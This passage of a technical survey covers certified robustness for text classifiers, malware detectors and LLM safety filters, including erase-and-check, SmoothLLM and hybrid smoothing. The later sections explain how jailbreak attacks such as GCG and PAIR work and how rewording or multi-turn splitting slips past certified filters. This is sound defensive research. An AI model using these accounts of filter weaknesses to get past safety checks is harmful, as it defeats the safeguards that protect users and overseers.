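On IMDB, CISS had 78.29% accuracy under ASCC, a strong substitution attack, so its certificates cover nearly all the texts on which the attack failed. The amount of noise barely affects its results. On Yelp, certified accuracy stayed between 90.1% and 90.5% as σ rose from 0.5 to 4, because the encoder can scale its output to match the noise. In contrast, increasing the noise in Ye and colleagues' method to make it more robust cut its clean accuracy from 96% to 82%.

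Zhang and colleagues object that the CISS radius is a distance in a learned space and does not correspond to a number of words. This is a problem for someone who wants to know how many arbitrary changes a text can withstand, but less so for a fixed synonym table, since the interval bounds show directly whether every permitted text lies within the radius. The greater limitation is that CISS requires the table in advance and must train its own encoder, so it cannot certify a model available only through an online service.

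The ranking of the methods also varies with the test. Zhang and colleagues write that their method certifies more texts against substitution than CISS in every setting, but in their results for BERT on IMDB, CISS certified more at the highest noise level (84.0%, against 78.8% for their method). At the lowest noise level, their method certified 89.6% and CISS 84.8%.

### Smoothing large language models

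The random copies and the vote require no access to a model's weights, which makes smoothing one of the few options for commercial language models. *CluCERT*, a method from December 2025, applies it to GPT-3.5 for two classification tasks and for GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems in which the final number serves as the label. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and the verifier keeps only the most important ones.
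2. The verifier chooses random positions in the shortened text and replaces the words there with synonyms.
3. A second model turns each copy into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups similar copies. The verifier keeps only the largest group.
4. GPT-3.5 labels these copies, and the most common label wins.
5. The verifier finds the largest number of changed words for which the winner's lead exceeds 2γΔ.

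Δ is the same quantity as in RanMASK. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and limits how often a visible change can alter the base model's answer. The tests used 2,000 texts per dataset, 1,000 copies per text and 95% confidence. They compared CluCERT with RanMASK and with SelfDenoise, a 2024 method that asks a language model to fill in the hidden words. All three worked on the shortened texts. The table gives the average certified radius in words:

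| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Clustering adds only 0.07 to 0.13 words, so most of the gain over SelfDenoise comes from the other steps. CluCERT is also about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, because looking up synonyms takes much less computation than generating replacements with a language model.

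CluCERT's synonym lookup undermines its proof. RanMASK's argument works because a blank contains no information about the word it replaced. CluCERT's proof likewise assumes that two texts produce identical copies whenever the verifier replaces every word that differs between them. But a synonym depends on the word it replaces. If an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", the verifier may replace "thoughtful" with "considerate" and "polite" with "courteous". The copies still differ, so the attacker can affect more of the votes than Δ allows.

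Other steps also weaken the guarantee. The verifier approximates γ with the winner's vote share, much as Zeng and colleagues do with β, which assumes that the attacker's choice of positions is unrelated to the base model's answers. The radius also applies only to the shortened text. Changing one word of the full text could alter the importance ranking, so that the verifier keeps different words and votes on a different text. The largest cluster of copies may also change when the text does, and the bound doesn't account for this. Without a proof that covers these steps, CluCERT's radii are estimates of how stable GPT-3.5's answers are under random synonym swaps, and an attacker may be able to alter an answer with fewer changes than the radius allows.

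## Certificates for insertions, deletions and typos

Most certificates compare the original and the altered text position by position, so a single inserted character invalidates the comparison. If someone types an extra letter at the start of a 200-character review, every later character moves one place to the right, and nearly every position holds a different character. Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two sequences of equal length differ, is undefined for texts of 200 and 201 characters. Inserting a word causes the same problem, and *CERT-ED* points out that one inserted word voids any certificate that covers only substitutions.

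Interval bounds have this problem because they need one range per position. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, explain that the method assumes an input of fixed length. Wider ranges would not help, because if any character could land at any position, each range would have to include the whole alphabet. The verifier would then have to prove that all texts of that length get the same label.

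The smoothing method of Zhang and colleagues allows words to move as long as the total distance they travel stays within a radius. For the shuffling noise used against deletions, that radius is never more than n, the number of words in the text. Deleting the first word moves the other n − 1 words up by one place each, and the method treats the deleted word as moving n − 1 places to the end, for a total of 2(n − 1). *CERT-ED* concludes that in a text of more than two words, the method cannot guarantee robustness to the deletion of an arbitrary word. The method can still cover deletions near the end, where fewer words move.

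### Edit distance

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. The words "stone" and "tones" differ at all five positions, so their Hamming distance is 5. Their edit distance is 2, because deleting the "s" at the front and adding one at the end turns the first into the second. One edit is not enough, because a single edit that keeps the length the same must be a substitution, which changes only one position.

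A computer finds the edit distance between two words by comparing their first letters. If they match, it removes both and continues. If not, it tries an insertion, a deletion and a substitution, adds 1 for the edit and keeps the smallest total. For "stone" and "tones", deleting the first "s" leaves "tone" and "tones", whose first four letters match. Inserting an "s" at the end is the second edit, so the distance is 2.

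Under this measure a missing or doubled letter is one edit, while two swapped letters, as in "flim" for "film", are two.

The number of edits needed to change a text depends on the unit. Replacing "good" with "terrible" takes one edit if the unit is a word, but eight if it is a character. Changing "into" to "in to" takes one character edit, the added space, but two word edits, a substitution and an insertion. RS-Del, the first of the methods below, counts edits to the bytes of a computer program. CERT-ED counts edits to words, AdaptDel to tokens (the words or other pieces into which a program splits a text), and LipsLev to characters.

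### Voting on what deletion leaves

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) adapts randomized smoothing to edit distance. It makes thousands of shortened copies of the input, deleting each symbol independently with probability p and closing the gaps. The base classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction. Although the method only deletes symbols, its certificate covers insertions and substitutions as well as deletions.

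This works because two similar texts leave many of the same remainders after deletion. For example, "stone" and "tones" both contain "tone". If p is 0.9, 90% of the copies of "stone" lose the initial "s", and 90% of the copies of "tones" lose the final "s". Both groups then consist of the same remainders of "tone" in the same proportions, even though its letters were at different positions in the two words.

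The bound follows from the same idea. Suppose the winning label has a share μ of the votes on the original text, and an attacker replaces r symbols. Apply the same random deletions to both texts. With probability pʳ, the deletions remove all r replaced symbols, so the two copies are identical and get the same label. In the remaining cases, whose share is 1 − pʳ, the attacker might turn every vote for the winner into a vote for another label. The winner's share after the attack is therefore at least:

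μ − 1 + pʳ

Insertions and deletions do slightly less damage than substitutions. After one insertion, a share p of the copies have lost the new symbol and look just like copies of the original, so the winner keeps at least pμ. After one deletion, the original is the altered text plus one symbol, so the same reasoning in reverse shows that the winner keeps at least (μ − 1 + p)/p. With μ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the winner keeps at least 0.850 after a substitution, 0.855 after an insertion and 0.944 after a deletion. Huang, Marchant and colleagues prove that the winner keeps at least μ − 1 + pʳ after any mixture of r edits.

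With two labels, the prediction is safe as long as the winner keeps more than half the votes. Setting the bound to at least 0.5 and solving for r gives the certified radius:

r = log(1.5 − μ) / log p, rounded down

For μ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the formula gives log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, so the certificate covers five edits. The lower bound on the winner's share is 0.54 after five edits and 0.48 after six. If the verifier deletes only half the symbols, the formula gives 0.86, which rounds down to zero edits. A single edit could then reduce the winner's share to 0.45.

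The radius is larger if the attacker can use only some operations. In the example with p = 0.9, the certificate covers 6 edits by an attacker who can only insert, and 21 by one who can only delete. Deletion is the least harmful because the base classifier must already classify texts that have lost most of their symbols.

Certifying several edits requires deleting most of the text, even when the vote is unanimous. With μ = 1, the formula becomes log 0.5 / log p, which is an upper limit on the radius for any classifier. A deletion rate of 80% can certify at most 3 edits, 90% at most 6, and 99% at most 68. Certifying ten edits requires a deletion rate of at least 93.3%.

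### Results on malware

Computer programs are long enough that they can still be classified after such heavy deletion. Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested their method on Windows files, using MalConv, a convolutional network that detects malicious files from their raw bytes. They trained it on files shortened by random deletion, because ordinary classifiers do badly when most of the input is missing.

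On one dataset, Sleipnir2, the unprotected network had 98.9% clean accuracy. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, the voting classifier still had 96.5%, and its median certified radius was 137 bytes. The largest possible radius at that deletion rate is 138 bytes, so the vote must have been nearly unanimous for at least half the files. Deleting 99.9% raised the median radius to 688 bytes but cut clean accuracy to 83.7%. On a second dataset, VTFeed, accuracy was already down to 86.9% at a deletion rate of 99%, where the median radius was 68 bytes.

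The abstract of *RS-Del* gives a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. That is a tiny part of a file (the median radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of the file's size), but many virus scanners look for fixed patterns of bytes, which small edits can break. When Huang, Marchant and colleagues ran a widely used set of such rules on a sample of files, 83% of the matches each depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker who edited those bytes would escape the rule.

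The method can also give one label larger radii in exchange for smaller radii for the other. Few people want to make a harmless program look malicious, so robustness matters mainly for files labelled as malware. Huang, Marchant and colleagues lowered the share of votes needed for that label, which increased its median radius to as much as 582 bytes without reducing clean accuracy.

### Moving the method to text

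*CERT-ED* applies random deletion to words and extends the proof to more than two labels. Making r edits can lower the winning label's share of the votes by up to 1 − pʳ and raise the runner-up's by the same amount, so the winning label's lead must exceed 2(1 − pʳ). If the winning label has 80% of the votes, the runner-up has 10% and p is 0.9, this certifies four edits. The two-label formula would certify only three, because it assumes that all the remaining votes go to one other label.

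The tests used RoBERTa as the base classifier, with 1,000 copies of each text for the prediction, another 4,000 for the certificate, and 95% confidence. They compared CERT-ED with RanMASK, which hides words instead of deleting them. The datasets were AG News, IMDB, SpamAssassin (e-mails), LUN (unreliable news) and SatNews (satirical news). Each cell for the two certified methods gives clean accuracy in per cent, then the median certified radius in words.

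| Dataset | Average words | Unprotected accuracy | RanMASK | CERT-ED | Words hidden or deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.84 | 93.91 / 2 | 93.33 / 2 | 80% |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.47 | 86.87 / 2 | 88.26 / 2 | 90% |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.02 | 97.65 / 6 | 97.81 / 6 | 90% |
| LUN | 270 | 99.16 | 97.91 / 6 | 98.28 / 6 | 90% |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.22 | 90.10 / 7 | 92.07 / 8 | 95% |

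CERT-ED is more accurate than RanMASK on four of the five datasets. The margins are small, but comparing the two at equal radii understates CERT-ED's advantage, because RanMASK's radius covers only substitutions. The texts within two edits of an input include every text within two substitutions, and many others.

*CERT-ED* compares its method with RanMASK by counting the texts that each certificate covers, assuming a vocabulary of 50,265 words. For two substitutions in a 38-word story, there are 703 pairs of positions and about 2.5 billion ways to fill each pair, which gives roughly 1.8 × 10¹² texts. At the same accuracy on SatNews, CERT-ED covers up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts as RanMASK. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, so the count is a better measure of the proof's strength than of protection against attacks that people would actually try.

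RanMASK does better than CERT-ED on AG News, probably because its blanks show how long the story was and where the visible words stood. This information helps most when few words remain. At a rate of 90%, RanMASK has a median radius of 4, compared with 3 for CERT-ED, and is slightly more accurate. On IMDB at 95%, CERT-ED does better, with an accuracy of 85.58%, while RanMASK's accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance.

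A higher deletion rate allows a larger certified radius but leaves less text for the base classifier to use. The table shows CERT-ED's clean accuracy and median radius at several deletion rates, along with the upper limit from the formula.

| Words deleted | Largest possible radius | AG News | IMDB | SpamAssassin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 94.76 / 0 | 94.34 / 0 | 98.19 / 0 |
| 80% | 3 | 93.33 / 2 | 89.60 / 1 | 97.81 / 3 |
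| 90% | 6 | 91.72 / 3 | 88.26 / 2 | 97.81 / 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 87.75 / 3 | 85.58 / 3 | 97.81 / 10 |
| 99% | 68 | 25.05 / 0 | 68.02 / 6 | 84.19 / 25 |

At a deletion rate of 50%, certifying a radius of 1 would require a vote share of 100%, which no finite sample can establish. At 99%, about two-thirds of the copies of a 38-word news story contain no words, so accuracy drops to chance. Spam e-mails and film reviews have almost the same average length, yet the certified radii are much larger for the spam filter than for the review classifier, probably because signs of spam occur throughout a message.

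As with RanMASK, a large certified radius may be undesirable for sentiment classification. In an example from Huang, Marchant and colleagues, "He likes cat" is one word away from "He hates cat", so a certified radius of 1 around either sentence forces the same label on both, and one of them is then labelled wrongly.

Deletion also saves time because the copies are shorter. With 90% of the words deleted, certifying a text took 2.4 to 5.8 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 4.0 to 17.8 seconds for RanMASK.

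Results under attack were more mixed. CERT-ED had higher accuracy than RanMASK in 38 of 50 comparisons, including every direct attack that substituted words or altered characters. But on AG News and IMDB, RanMASK did better against the two attacks that can insert words, even though its certificates don't cover insertions. On IMDB, for example, RanMASK kept 81.9% accuracy under the insertion attack BAE-I, while CERT-ED kept 71.1%.

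The time limit may explain this result. Each attack had ten minutes per text, and an attack that ran out of time counted as a failure. Because CERT-ED runs faster, attackers could try more variants against it. In one attack on AG News, they made an average of 8,891 queries to CERT-ED and 4,253 to RanMASK. These accuracies therefore depend partly on how slow each defence is, and slowness doesn't protect against an attacker with more time.

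### Fitting the deletion rate to the length

A single deletion rate suits some texts better than others. Deleting 95% of a 40-word story leaves two words, but deleting 95% of a 1,000-word article leaves fifty. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore increase the rate for longer texts. If a text has n words, their method deletes each one with probability:

the larger of p₀ and 1 − k/n

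Here p₀ is the minimum deletion rate, and k is the number of words that would remain in a text of average length at that rate. If p₀ is 0.9 and the average length is 230 words, k is 23. The deletion rate is then 0.95 for a text of 460 words and 0.98 for a text of 1,150 words, so both keep 23 words on average. The largest possible radius is 6 for the average text, 13 for the 460-word text and 34 for the 1,150-word text. Texts shorter than 230 words keep the minimum rate, because a lower one could leave them with no certificate.

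The variable rate makes the proof harder. When an attacker inserts a word into the 460-word text, the rate rises from 0.95 to about 0.9501, so a remainder that the two texts share no longer has the same probability for both. The size of the change depends on the remainder's length. The verifier finds the worst case by assuming that the base classifier votes for the winner on the remainders whose probability drops most. Since the rate depends only on length, the verifier can check each combination of numbers of insertions, deletions and substitutions instead of every altered text.

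A second version, AdaptDel+, groups the training texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep for each group. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues tested both versions on Yelp reviews with five possible labels, SpamAssassin, IMDB and LUN. Clean accuracy stayed within two percentage points of CERT-ED and RanMASK, while the mean certified radius was more than 50% larger on average. The gains were greatest for long texts, and the results were mixed for the shorter half of the Yelp reviews.

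The abstract reports that the median number of covered texts grew by "up to 30 orders of magnitude". This corresponds to only about four more edits, because each additional edit multiplies the count by millions. In the CERT-ED tests on spam e-mails, for example, the median radius rose from 6 to 10 words and the count grew by 28 orders of magnitude.

### Bounding the change per edit

Random deletion needs thousands of runs of the network and gives a statistical guarantee. LipsLev, by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, gives a deterministic guarantee from a single run, but only for small convolutional networks. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of distance between inputs. LipsLev measures this distance in single-character edits, while growth bounds apply the same principle to shifts in a word's vector.

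Let g(x) be the margin at text x, the winning label's score minus a rival's. Suppose that for every pair of texts:

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ G × (edit distance between x and x′)

Each edit then lowers the margin g(x) by at most G, so the certified radius is g(x)/G, rounded down. If g(x) is 3.4 and G is 1.5, the radius is 2. If there are several rivals, the certified radius is the smallest one computed across them.

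To find G, Abad Rocamora and colleagues bound how much each layer can magnify a change, then multiply the results:

- **Character vectors:** the length of the longest vector, or the largest distance between two vectors if that is greater. An insertion adds one vector, and a substitution exchanges one for another.
- **Convolutional layer:** the sizes of the filter's weight tables, added up over the positions in its window.
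- **Final layer:** the size of the difference between the two labels' weights.

Between layers, the text is a sequence of vectors instead of characters, so the method requires a version of edit distance for vectors. It uses ERP distance, which adds the length of each inserted or deleted vector and, for each substitution, the distance between the old vector and the new one.

An insertion still shifts everything after it, but the filter produces the same outputs for the shifted text, just at later positions. The network adds up the outputs over all positions, so only the windows around the edit change the sum.

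In ordinary networks, G is far too large for useful certificates. One network trained normally on SST-2 had a G of about 2,850 and no certified texts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by its bound during training, which keeps G at or below 1. They also tried adding a penalty on G to the training loss, but the resulting networks either had almost no certified texts or gave nearly every sentence the same label.

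For each dataset, the table shows the network with the highest certified accuracy at distance 1. True robust accuracy is computed by classifying every text within one edit of the input. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | True robust accuracy, 1 edit | Interval bounds, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 13.93 |
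| SST-2 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 19.00 | 18.69 | 1.83 |
| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 61.50 | 31.37 | 5.90 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 91.33 | 75.33 |

On AG News, LipsLev certifies 38.80% of texts against any one character edit and 13.93% against any two. The true figure for one edit is 62.07%, so LipsLev fails to certify more than a third of the robust texts. The true figure for two edits is unknown but at most 46.47%, the accuracy under a character-level attack called Charmer. The Fake-News results are much better, probably because one character matters less in a long article, but they come from only 50 texts.

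Most of these certified accuracies are too low to be useful. A classifier that gives every text the same label would have a certified accuracy of about 25% on AG News, 50% on IMDB and 56% on SST-2. LipsLev beats such a classifier only on AG News at distance 1 and perhaps on Fake-News. The restriction on G also sharply lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 validation data, from 86–89% to 63–67%.

LipsLev's strength is its speed. For the AG News network in the table, it took 0.0097 seconds per text, while checking every text within one edit took 29.12 seconds, about 3,000 times as long. For the other two networks trained on AG News, LipsLev was about 11,000 times as fast, which matches the "4 orders of magnitude" in the abstract.

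Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted interval bounds to insertions by running the first layers on every altered text, which made them slightly slower than the full check. An AG News story can have up to 85,686 texts within one edit, compared with 722 under the 2019 keyboard model. So many texts made it impractical to train networks for interval bounds, so the comparison uses networks trained for LipsLev. Even so, interval bounds certified about twice as many IMDB reviews as LipsLev at distance 1, though they could not handle two edits.

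Abad Rocamora and colleagues list several obstacles to extending LipsLev to transformers. Most transformers take tokens as input, and adding one character can change how the surrounding letters are grouped into tokens. Transformers that take single characters as input avoid this problem but tend to classify poorly. Standard self-attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Comparing the methods

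| Method | Unit | Operations covered | Guarantee | Cost per text | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-Del | byte | insert, delete, substitute | statistical | thousands of runs | 91% certified accuracy on malware at 128 bytes |
| CERT-ED | word | insert, delete, substitute | statistical | 5,000 runs, 2.4–5.8 seconds | SpamAssassin: 97.81% clean accuracy, median radius 10 |
| AdaptDel | token | insert, delete, substitute | statistical | 5,000 runs | mean radius over 50% larger than earlier methods, on average |
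| LipsLev | character | insert, delete, substitute | deterministic | one run, under 0.02 seconds | AG News: 38.80% certified accuracy at 1 edit, 13.93% at 2 |

Radii measured in words and in characters are hard to compare, but a certificate for word edits also covers some character edits. Any number of typos within a single word amounts to one word edit. Adding or removing a space amounts to at most two. A radius of two words therefore covers any single character edit, and any two character edits that leave the spaces unchanged.

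On AG News, CERT-ED has a median certified radius of 2 words and a clean accuracy of 93.33%. At least half of the stories therefore have a radius of 2 or more. Even if these included every misclassified story, at least 43% of all stories would be both correctly classified and certified against any one character edit. The corresponding figure for LipsLev is 38.80%, with a clean accuracy of 74.80%. Random deletion is therefore the better choice for typos as well as for whole words, unless the user needs a deterministic proof or cannot run the classifier thousands of times per text.

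## Certificates for prompts and safety filters

Safety filters label prompts (the texts users send to a language model) as harmful or safe. They face different attackers from the classifiers in the earlier sections. These attackers have no human reader to fool, so they have no reason to keep their changes small or natural, and many known attacks append a long string of gibberish to a harmful request. As with malware, the attackers want only one kind of mistake, a harmful input that passes as safe. The proof therefore has to cover only the label "harmful", which makes it much simpler than a proof for a majority vote.

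### Erasing what an attacker may have added

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced erase-and-check, a procedure that works with any existing filter. It assumes that the attacker leaves a harmful prompt intact and adds at most d tokens. If the attacker can add them only at the end, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
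2. Erase the last token and run the filter on the remainder, then do the same with the last two tokens, the last three, and so on up to d.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these texts.

Suppose the attacker appends six tokens to a harmful prompt P. Erasing the last six tokens restores P, so if the filter flags P, erase-and-check flags the attacked prompt, whatever the six tokens were. The same argument works for any number of appended tokens up to d.

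The proof depends on the filter detecting the bare prompt. If the filter misses P, it may still flag another remainder, but this isn't guaranteed. The certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore the filter's ordinary detection rate on unattacked ones, which Kumar and colleagues could measure without running any attack. They used 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset. Llama 2, an open language model instructed to act as a filter, detected 92% of them. After training on 400 of these requests, DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, detected all of the other 120. Since the test and training requests came from the same dataset, 100% probably overstates how well this filter would detect harmful requests from other sources.

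Neither figure falls as d grows, unlike the certified accuracy of smoothing methods. Without erase-and-check, the DistilBERT filter's detection rate fell to zero against 12 tokens added by GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose the tokens.

### The number of checks

A larger d takes more time and causes more false alarms. How quickly both increase depends on where the attacker may put the added tokens. In the table, n is the length of the attacked prompt in tokens. AdvBench requests average 16 tokens, so the last column uses a 36-token prompt, 20 of which the attacker may have added.

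| Position of the added tokens | What the procedure erases | Growth in checks | Checks for n = 36, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | Each ending of up to d tokens | d | 21 |
| One block anywhere | Each block of up to d tokens | n × d | 531 |
| k blocks anywhere | Each combination of k such blocks | (n × d)ᵏ | at most 518,400 for k = 2 |
| Scattered anywhere | Each set of up to d tokens | nᵈ | about 55 billion |

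With DistilBERT, checking a safe prompt for one added block of up to 30 tokens took at most 0.3 seconds. For scattered tokens, the time rose from 0.32 seconds at d = 2 to 28.11 seconds at d = 6. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens, so the faster versions covered the attacks known at the time.

Each check is also another chance to flag a safe prompt by mistake. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless fragments, and its errors were independent, 21 checks would flag 19% of safe prompts and 531 checks would flag nearly all of them. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the measured rates were much lower, at 3% for the Llama 2 version and 2% for the DistilBERT version. The errors are not independent, because neighbouring fragments are nearly the same. To prepare the filters for fragments, Kumar and colleagues also instructed Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if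 a request was short and incomplete, and trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts.

The safe prompts in this test were easy, on topics such as solar energy and the life of Marie Curie. A harder case would be "How do I kill my neighbour's weeds?" If the filter flags "How do I kill my neighbour", erase-and-check has to flag the gardening question too, which is the same problem as allowing "bad" to replace "good".

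Kumar and colleagues also compared their rule with a majority vote over the same remainders. If the filter flags s remainders, the vote can certify at most s − 1 added tokens, and never more than d/2. With d = 20 and four flagged remainders, the limit is three tokens. Pieces of a harmful request are often harmless, so s can easily be small. Erase-and-check needs only one flagged remainder and can certify all 20 tokens.

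A faster version checks a random 30% of the remainders. It detected more than 90% of prompts attacked with up to 20 tokens, in under 0.03 seconds each. But it has no certificate, because it may skip the one remainder that the proof depends on.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) protects the language model itself instead of a separate filter. It makes N copies of the prompt and randomly replaces a share q of the characters in each. The language model answers every copy, and a judge, usually another program, decides which answers are harmful. If more than half are harmful, the method returns one of the harmful answers. Otherwise it returns a harmless one.

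This works against GCG because a few typos are enough to break the strings that GCG adds. With more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to below 1% on the open model Vicuna, and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. The random typos can also make answers to ordinary prompts less accurate. With 5% of the characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

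The guarantee rests on an assumption about the added string. Robey and colleagues call a string *k-unstable* if the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change, and succeeds otherwise. The probability α that one copy is harmless is then the probability that the random typos hit the string at least k times. The defence succeeds if at least half the copies are harmless, which has the probability:

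sum of C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ over all t from N/2 to N

Here N is even, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the N copies. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the added string, and the method replaces 24 characters in each copy. On average, 10 of these are in the added string. If k is 6, α is 0.978, ignoring the small chance that a random character matches the one it replaces. With ten copies, the attack would succeed about twice in 100 million attempts.

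The arithmetic is sound, but the attacker chooses the string and has no reason to choose a k-unstable one. Unlike a certificate from random masking or deletion, SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only k-unstable attacks, and the defender cannot tell from a new prompt whether its attack is k-unstable. Robey and colleagues call the k-instability assumption "simplifying".

Attacks written in ordinary language are less likely to satisfy SmoothLLM's assumption that changing a few characters breaks an attack, because readable text usually remains understandable despite a few typos. One such attack, PAIR, uses a second language model to reword the request. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

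### A probabilistic version of the assumption

In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the assumption on small versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it rarely holds. The attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, without dropping to zero at any particular k. They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more of its characters have changed. This multiplies the lower limit on α by 1 − ε, and setting ε to 0 recovers the original guarantee.

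In their worked case, a curve fitted to GCG's results on Llama 2 gives the success rate after k changes as:

0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The rate falls below 5% at k = 5.49, so they set k to 6 and ε to 0.05. In the 240-character example, α drops from 0.978 to 0.929, and the chance that the attack beats ten copies rises from about 2 in 100 million to about 2 in 100,000.

The new assumption fits the data better, but the formula is valid only if ε holds for each added string separately, and the fitted curve describes only the average over many attacks. An average success rate of 5% could also mean that 5% of the strings survive any number of typos and the rest always fail. Ten copies would then stop 95% of the attacks instead of 99.998%.

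The constant 0.013 in the fitted curve implies that some attacks succeed however many characters change, which is consistent with a few such strings. But part of the constant may be measurement error. Robey and colleagues note that some judges count an answer as harmful when the model only complains that the prompt makes no sense.

The result is therefore best treated as a forecast for attacks like those already measured. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that PAIR would need a larger k for the same ε, and that their fitted values may not apply to other models.

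### Buying certificates by narrowing the set

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies a filter that judges text and images together, without assuming that the attack is fragile. The paper tests this on memes whose caption and picture the filter considers safe separately but unsafe in combination. Separate certificates for text and images are not enough because the attacker may change both. Suppose the filter labels a meme "unsafe" when more than 50% of its noisy copies get that label, and 60% do. If a change to the text and a change to the picture can each remove 8 points, either one alone leaves 52%, but together they may leave only 44%.

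The verifier instead computes one bound for both changes. It adds Gaussian noise to the picture and gives each exposed token a probability β of being replaced with a random one. For every possible noisy pair of text and picture, it divides the pair's probability after the attack by its probability before. This ratio is the text's ratio multiplied by the picture's. In the worst case, all the "unsafe" votes come from the pairs with the lowest ratios, since the attack reduces their probability the most. The bound is the share of "unsafe" votes that would remain in that case.

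How much the noise harms the filter depends on which tokens the attacker may change. The table gives the smoothed filter's accuracy in per cent, with no noise on the picture:

| Share of exposed tokens replaced (β) | Any token may change | Only appended tokens may change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 10% | 75.71 | 100.00 |
| 25% | 32.38 | 94.85 |
| 50% | 3.81 | 88.84 |

Both columns use the same filter, so the gap between 32.38% and 94.85% comes from guaranteeing robustness against a narrower set of attacks. If the attacker may change any token, the verifier has to add noise to the whole caption, which at β = 25% destroys about a quarter of the words the filter needs. If the attacker can only append tokens, the verifier adds noise only to those and leaves the original caption intact.

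The certificates also cover more changes when tokens can only be appended. At β = 25%, they cover an average of 3.07 appended tokens, compared with 0.33 tokens when any token may change. An average of 0.33 means that at least two-thirds of the memes in that comparison have no certificate against even one changed token, even though Delattre and colleagues had already excluded memes that no method could certify. Some of these failures are probably desirable. For example, changing "love" to "hate" in the caption "Look how many people love you" can flip the filter's label.

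Both averages also depend on a very low threshold. The smoothed filter labels a meme unsafe if more than 0.0046% (about one in 22,000) of its noisy copies are unsafe. Like erase-and-check's rule of flagging a prompt if any one remainder is flagged, the low threshold makes harmful inputs easier to certify but increases the risk of false alarms. A majority vote would give smaller certified budgets.

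Restricting the noise to appended tokens also requires knowing where the original text ends. This boundary is clear when an application attaches outside documents to its own fixed instruction, but a public chatbot receives the whole prompt as one text. Erase-and-check does not need the boundary because it tries every possible ending.

A narrow set can still contain a huge number of texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ ways to append 20 tokens to a request, and erase-and-check covers all of them with 21 runs of the filter. But all these prompts contain the original request word for word, so replacing a single word of the request, or rephrasing it, takes the prompt outside the set. Append-only certificates are therefore useful against attacks like GCG, but an attacker who knows about them can switch to another method.

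### Certified filters in 2026

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) certifies regions that represent kinds of harmful content instead of listing permitted edits. The classifiers it examines convert a score into a probability with the sigmoid function, which always rises with the score. A verifier can therefore calculate exactly whether a whole region lies above the threshold for "harmful" or contains a point that the classifier would miss. Certified coverage was 90% for a classifier based on GPT-2, 80% for one based on Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for one based on BERT. A more cautious threshold raised BERT's coverage to 100%. A classifier that flags everything would also reach 100%, so coverage means little without the false-alarm rate.

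*CluCERT* also uses its smoothing method to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The gaps in its proof, such as synonyms that reveal which word they replaced, matter more against jailbreaks because attackers look for such gaps.

The evidence for these methods comes from research datasets, not from filters in everyday use. Kumarappan and Mehrotra describe a hypothetical organization that chooses k, ε and the number of copies before deploying Llama 2. Running time would limit some methods in practice. Delattre and colleagues needed about 500 seconds per input on a data-centre graphics processor to certify a full range of text and image changes, and a faster version took 44 seconds but certified smaller changes. Erase-and-check with DistilBERT is fast enough to run on every prompt if it only has to cover a suffix or a single inserted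 block.

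## Why paraphrase, reframing and multi-turn rewording fall outside

An attacker who faces a certified filter can rewrite a request instead of adding gibberish to it. Certificates for word swaps and small edits rarely cover such rewrites because most paraphrases lie outside the perturbation set, and tighter bounds or faster verifiers would not change that. Increasing the allowed distance would add sentences with the opposite meaning before it added those paraphrases. A deployed filter also never receives the attacker's original wording, and an attacker can spread a harmful purpose over several messages that are each harmless on their own.

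### No certificate reaches beyond its perturbation set

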